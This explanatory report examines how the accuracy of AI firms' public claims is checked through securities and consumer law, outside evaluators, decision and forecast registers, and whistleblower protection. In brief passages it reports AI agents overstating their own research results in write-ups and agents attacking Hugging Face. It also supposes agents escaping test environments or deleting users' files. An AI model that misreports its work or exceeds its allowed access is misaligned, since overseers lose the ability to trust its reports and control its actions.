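The SEC could not easily replace investor class actions. Class-action settlements returned $3.7 billion to investors in 2024, while SEC enforcement recovered $345 million, according to Labaton Keller Sucharow's *SpaceX's IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize*. The firm earns fees from such lawsuits, but the difference is large. Companies argue that class actions are expensive and that many have little merit, and the record of early dismissals gives that argument some support.

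The SEC used to block companies from going public if they required shareholders to arbitrate their claims, but it dropped its objection in September 2025 and left the courts to decide whether such clauses are valid. The clauses may be invalid under the Securities Act, which voids any provision that makes an investor waive compliance with the Act, if judges find that a ban on suing together amounts to such a waiver. Delaware has prohibited companies incorporated there from forcing internal corporate disputes into arbitration, so Anthropic, a Delaware company, would find it harder to adopt a clause like SpaceX's.

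### The FTC and claims made to customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices what companies tell their customers. It can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, without proving intent to deceive. It also expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it, a rule that comes closer than the others here to treating an overclaim as an offence in itself.

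In 2025, the FTC brought a case against Workado for advertising that its tool could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The FTC said that independent testing on general text found 53% accuracy, little better than a coin toss, because the developers had built the underlying model to classify academic writing. Workado agreed not to make such claims again without reliable evidence. The FTC did not fine Workado, since it usually cannot impose a fine for a first deceptive claim.

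In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reported that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and could force it to change how it designs its models.

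A subpoena is a demand for information, so the FTC has not yet accused either firm of anything. The subjects of the inquiry suggest that the FTC is more interested in understated risks than in exaggerated abilities. If a company told customers that its agents stayed within their limits while its staff knew of cases where they had not, the FTC could treat that as deception even if no investor lost money. It would have more difficulty with a forecast about AGI, because customers do not need to believe the forecast to buy a subscription.

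### Accuracy or caveats

Legal liability seems to make companies more careful about present facts. SpaceX, for example, was more cautious about its planned Mars colony in its accounts than in its mission statement. Unlike interviews, a company's accounts go through lawyers and auditors before anyone signs them.

The improvement is limited because a company can satisfy its lawyers with a correct number and still leave readers unsure what it measures, as with Anthropic's figure for code contributions.

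The law often leads companies to issue standard warnings about risks. Several AI lawsuits accuse companies of describing a problem as something that might happen when it already had. In May 2026 a federal appeals court considered this complaint in a case against the clothing company Gap, which had warned that it might misjudge demand without saying that it already had. The court ruled for Gap because investors know that every clothing retailer sometimes misjudges demand. But it distinguished such common risks from specific events. By that reasoning, an AI firm that warned its agents "may" break out of a test environment, after one had already done so, would have a much weaker defense than Gap did.

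Settling a fraud claim costs a large company relatively little. *Securities Class Action Trends* (Brien, De Jarnette and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, the typical settlement was 5.4% of the estimated losses, and cases took a median of 3.7 years to settle. Insurance often covers the payment. The risk of such a claim may therefore do little to deter an executive who expects to sell shares within a year.

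The SEC is now considering whether companies should disclose less. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, has suggested a new safe harbour for companies that fail to report how highly publicised events affect their business (Corso, *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos*, 2026). A proposal in May would let large newly listed companies avoid some of the fullest disclosures for up to five years (Bloomberg Tax, *SEC Floats Reducing Issuer Disclosures in Push for More IPOs*, 2026). In December 2025, however, the SEC's investor advisory committee had called for more disclosure. It recommended guidance that would require companies to explain how AI affects them, because existing statements were too inconsistent to compare.

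The SEC could encourage better forecasts without waiting for Congress, because the law lets it make exceptions to the safe harbour's exclusions. It could protect a forecast made in an initial public offering on condition that the company defines its terms, gives a date and describes the evidence, including any conflicting internal forecast. This would address Rose's complaint about silence. A chief executive who wanted protection for "AGI by 2028" would have to define AGI for investors and explain why the company expected it by then.

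## Outside testing, public records and whistleblowers

If a company defined AGI in its prospectus, its forecast would become testable, but someone would still have to test it. Ideally that person would gain nothing from the result and could see all the evidence. Few people meet both conditions, because the firms keep much of the evidence about frontier models private.

### Testing a claim step by step

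The hypothetical chief executive said "Our agent can do a software engineer's job" after the agent had finished 120 of 200 tasks. An outside tester would first need a more precise claim, such as "Our agent finishes at least 70% of coding tasks that take a skilled engineer a day."

Before anyone sees a result, the company and the tester agree where the tasks will come from, how many attempts the agent gets, how much it may spend and who decides whether a task is finished. They also decide how to count a run in which the agent finishes the task but deletes somebody's files. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) compares this with medical trials, where researchers write down beforehand what counts as a pass so that nobody can change it later.

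The tester also needs access to the version of the agent that customers will use and full logs of what it did. The tasks should be new to the developer, or the agent may have been trained on the answers.

Finally, the tester publishes the result whatever it is. If the agent's true success rate is 70%, chance alone could easily produce any score from 64% to 76% on a test of 200 tasks. A company that commissioned five such tests and published only the best would report about 74% on average, without falsifying any results.

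### Proofs, benchmarks and research trials

A computer-checked proof requires very little trust in the company that produced it. A program such as Lean checks every step against a small set of logical rules, and anyone can download the proof and rerun the check. The check shows whether the theorem follows, but not whether someone translated the problem correctly. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning. The check also doesn't show how much help the model had.

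Benchmark scores depend heavily on who sets up the test. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize foundation verified the score, but the run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Comparing Astra's 100% with Claude's 79% therefore puts the two models in the wrong order for the standard test.

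Both of Astra's scores are useful. The higher one shows what the model can do with a suitable harness, the software around a model, and the lower one allows a fairer comparison with other models. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said at a conference in October that a harness can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. An honest announcement would give the setup along with the score.

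Claims about research ability are the hardest to test, because a researcher has to choose which ideas to pursue and recognise when one has failed. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most benchmarks avoid testing these judgments by setting narrow tasks whose answers are easy to verify.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI described a more open-ended trial it had run. Epoch asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and that the models had not seen. The agents could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a model's score from 50 to 60, the agents' methods would have raised it to 51.5 and 50.2. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups,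 so a company that relied on its agents' reports could overclaim without meaning to.

Epoch AI also tested two newer models, which did better but did not fully solve the task. These models had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are hard to compare with the others. Each such trial needs a discovery that the models have not yet been exposed to, so testers cannot simply rerun an old trial on every new release.

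Testers can also take fresh questions from unpublished papers. In a July 2026 study, agents had six days to answer the central questions of two such papers, and the papers' own authors graded the work. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. Two papers are too few to give a success rate, and authors may favour their own approach to a problem. The trials are still much better evidence about research ability than a high score on short coding tasks, though firms have since released stronger models.

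### Evaluators inside the firms

Outsiders cannot test a model that a firm keeps to itself. Testing just before release can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic began with METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced its four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

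| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose them? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| How many people, and for how long? | Six people, with no announced end date | Six from Apollo Research for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks |
| What can they see? | Internal tools, with access like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Whatever each agreement covers, such as OpenAI's internal alignment tests for Transluce |
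| What can the firm hold back? | Anything in agreed categories of sensitive information, and Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Confidential information |
| Can the firm stop or delay publication? | It has no veto over findings | It can ask for a delay |

OpenAI's arrangement is a pilot. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found it much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agreed that it fell short of the promise but praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI also agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work. Readers can then tell whether an assessor found no problem or was not allowed to look.

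For a report on Anthropic, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. When they included other developers' models in the benchmark analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4 times.

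This work let METR compare one of Anthropic's public statements with the company's private evidence. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version put the central estimate just below 2. In that version, Anthropic added that the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

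Anthropic's sentence was defensible, but a reader could easily have imagined a figure of 1.3. The sentence counts as understatement because Anthropic treats AI that speeds up AI research as a source of risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

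Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this was because the information could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but the same redactions would also protect a company from embarrassment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on an earlier pilot at four companies, reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions it listed.

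Halfway through the November assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so nobody outside Anthropic knows what the check would have found.

### Who pays the checker

Auditors have long faced a similar conflict, because they risk losing their fee if they upset a client. Enron paid Arthur Andersen millions of dollars to audit its books, and Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. US law now puts the directors on a listed company's audit committee in charge of hiring the auditor. It also bans auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, but companies still pay for their own audits.

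METR avoids part of this problem. It relies on donations, and its fundraising page says it cannot accept any from employees of frontier AI companies. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it used free tokens, units of AI use that Anthropic normally sells. Apollo Research offers a monitoring tool called Watcher, so AI developers could also be its customers.

METR still depends on the firms for access. It acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether companies give it access again. It also disclosed that a team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, received before or during the work, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's contribution.

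*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some AI company employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke.

The criticism that METR lacks authority is convincing, since no evaluator can make Anthropic do anything. But METR has published unwelcome findings. METR (2026) wrote in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions. Gyges wrote in September, before METR criticised the redactions.

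Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that a bank does not pay its supervisor and that a supervisor can order a bank to stop. They propose paying evaluators from a fund that all the firms contribute to, and giving them the power to halt a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. They admit that such powers alone are not enough. The Swiss regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

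*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, that supports the common fund. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and remeasured some of the pollution to check their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The regulator changed several things at once, so the study cannot show how much the source of the money mattered. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than a model's ability to do research.

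Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

### A map of powers and a record of decisions

Evaluators can examine only a few questions at a time. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose two public documents that would help outsiders follow the rest. The first is a governance map, which lists who holds each important power, who can override that person, and who must be told about an override. OpenAI's map would list Altman or his delegate as able to release a model, and the foundation's safety committee as able to overrule that decision. If the map also covered who approves public claims about AGI, there would be no one to list.

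The second is a decision register, in which a firm records each consequential decision before acting on it. An entry covers five points:

1. Who supplied the evidence.
2. Who challenged the decision beforehand, and what they said.
3. Who decided.
4. Whether anyone could still stop or undo it.
5. What happened afterwards.

An outside supervisor would read the full entry. The public would see a summary that named the person who decided but withheld the names of those who objected, so that a junior employee could object safely. A later review would judge whether the decision was reasonable given what people knew at the time.

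The proposal is about dangerous decisions, but it would suit public claims too. Before a chief executive announced AGI, the register would show which test results they had seen and who thought the claim went too far. A firm could defeat the register by writing down objections after the decision was final, or by choosing someone agreeable to object. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect many firms to publish answers that sound good but cannot be checked. They want an answer to count only if it includes a name, a date, a number and an honest account of whether anyone has used or tested the power to stop. The authors do not claim to have proved that the register would work, and three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions.

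### A register of dated forecasts

Forecasts need a separate register, because no one can check them until later. Some forecasters already publish dated probabilities. FutureSearch, for example, gave about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one of its own thresholds for automated AI research by the end of 2027. But the outcome depends on what DeepMind chooses to report, so a good register would also name an outside judge.

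The entry below is for an invented chief executive.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 10 January 2026 |
| Exact words | "By the autumn, our AI will be doing the work of our best researchers." |
| Agreed test | An agent gets at least half the gain of a new human training method that it has not seen |
| Deadline | 31 October 2026 |
| Stated chance | 60% |
| Evidence for | The firm's last three models achieved 3%, 9% and 20% of the gain on similar tests |
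| Evidence against | Two senior researchers at the firm expect it to take until 2028 |
| Speaker's stake | 4% of the firm's shares, with a staff share sale due in March |
| Judge | A university laboratory with no money from the firm |
| Revision | 15 June 2026: lowered to 45% after a disappointing model |
| Result | Not met. The best agent achieved 31% of the gain. |

The agreed test is much easier to pass than the speaker's words suggest. It requires only half of one method's gain, which falls far short of the work of the firm's best researchers. A reader of the register would see this in January, before the share sale.

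A simple way to score the forecast is to square the difference between the stated chance and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. With an outcome of 0, the original 60% scores 0.36, the revised 45% scores about 0.20, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Readers can learn almost nothing about a forecaster's skill from one entry, but they could learn a good deal from several dozen. The keeper could also leave failed entries open to record whether the predictions came true late.

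Participation would be voluntary. If an executive refused, the keeper could record their public statement and write "speaker gave no definition" beside it. Sceptics who say AI will never do something would get the same treatment. The main risk is that executives would make vaguer statements, so the keeper should publish the number of undefined claims next to each person's score.

### Whistleblowers

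Registers and evaluators depend on what a company writes down or lets people see. Employees may know about a test that the company ran but never recorded, but they may keep quiet because bad news can lower the value of their shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise the company and warned that they could lose their vested shares if they refused. It dropped the terms after journalists reported them.

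Most whistleblower laws were written for people who report crimes or danger. The table shows how the main ones apply to staff at AI companies.

| Law | Whom it mainly protects | Danger | False claims about capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2025 law on frontier AI | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, if it is specific, substantial and catastrophic | Only if the claim breaks that law, for example by misleading people about catastrophic risk |
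| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | If they reasonably suspect that someone broke a law | The same |
| US securities law | Staff of listed companies, and anyone who reports to the SEC | Only if the company misled investors about it | Yes, if they reasonably believe it broke securities law |
| EU whistleblower directive | Staff, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Yes, if it involves a breach of the AI Act or other listed EU laws | If it breaks listed rules on consumers or financial markets |
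| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill from 2025 | Employees and contractors | Yes, even if nobody broke a law | Only if it breaks a federal law |

California's 2025 law also requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel and tell their directors about the reports every quarter. This could get bad news to the board even if the chief executive would rather keep it uninformed. But the channel covers only catastrophic risks and breaches of the law itself, so it would not help a marketing engineer who finds an inflated test score. In August 2026, the EU began protecting people who report breaches of its AI Act, but that protection is of little practical use to an engineer in San Francisco.

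Suppose an engineer learns that their company removed the hardest tasks from a test after seeing the results, then announced that its model, which is harmless, had reached AGI. At Anthropic, which is now publicly listed, federal law would protect the engineer from dismissal for telling a supervisor if they reasonably believed that the company was defrauding its shareholders. At OpenAI, which is still private, the engineer would normally have to report to the SEC first to get comparable federal protection. California's general whistleblower law would protect an internal report at either firm, but only if the engineer reasonably suspected that the company's claim was illegal. An exaggerated claim about AGI may not be illegal, because the term is so loosely defined.

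The US bill would do little to change this. It would protect people who report substantial dangers that no law yet covers, as a group of current and former AI company employees requested in their 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*. It would not similarly protect people who report exaggeration that breaks no law.

Money could encourage more reports. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, but only when the penalties exceed $1 million. Its penalties against the AI-washing firms Delphia and Global Predictions were well below that, so an employee who had exposed either firm would have received nothing.
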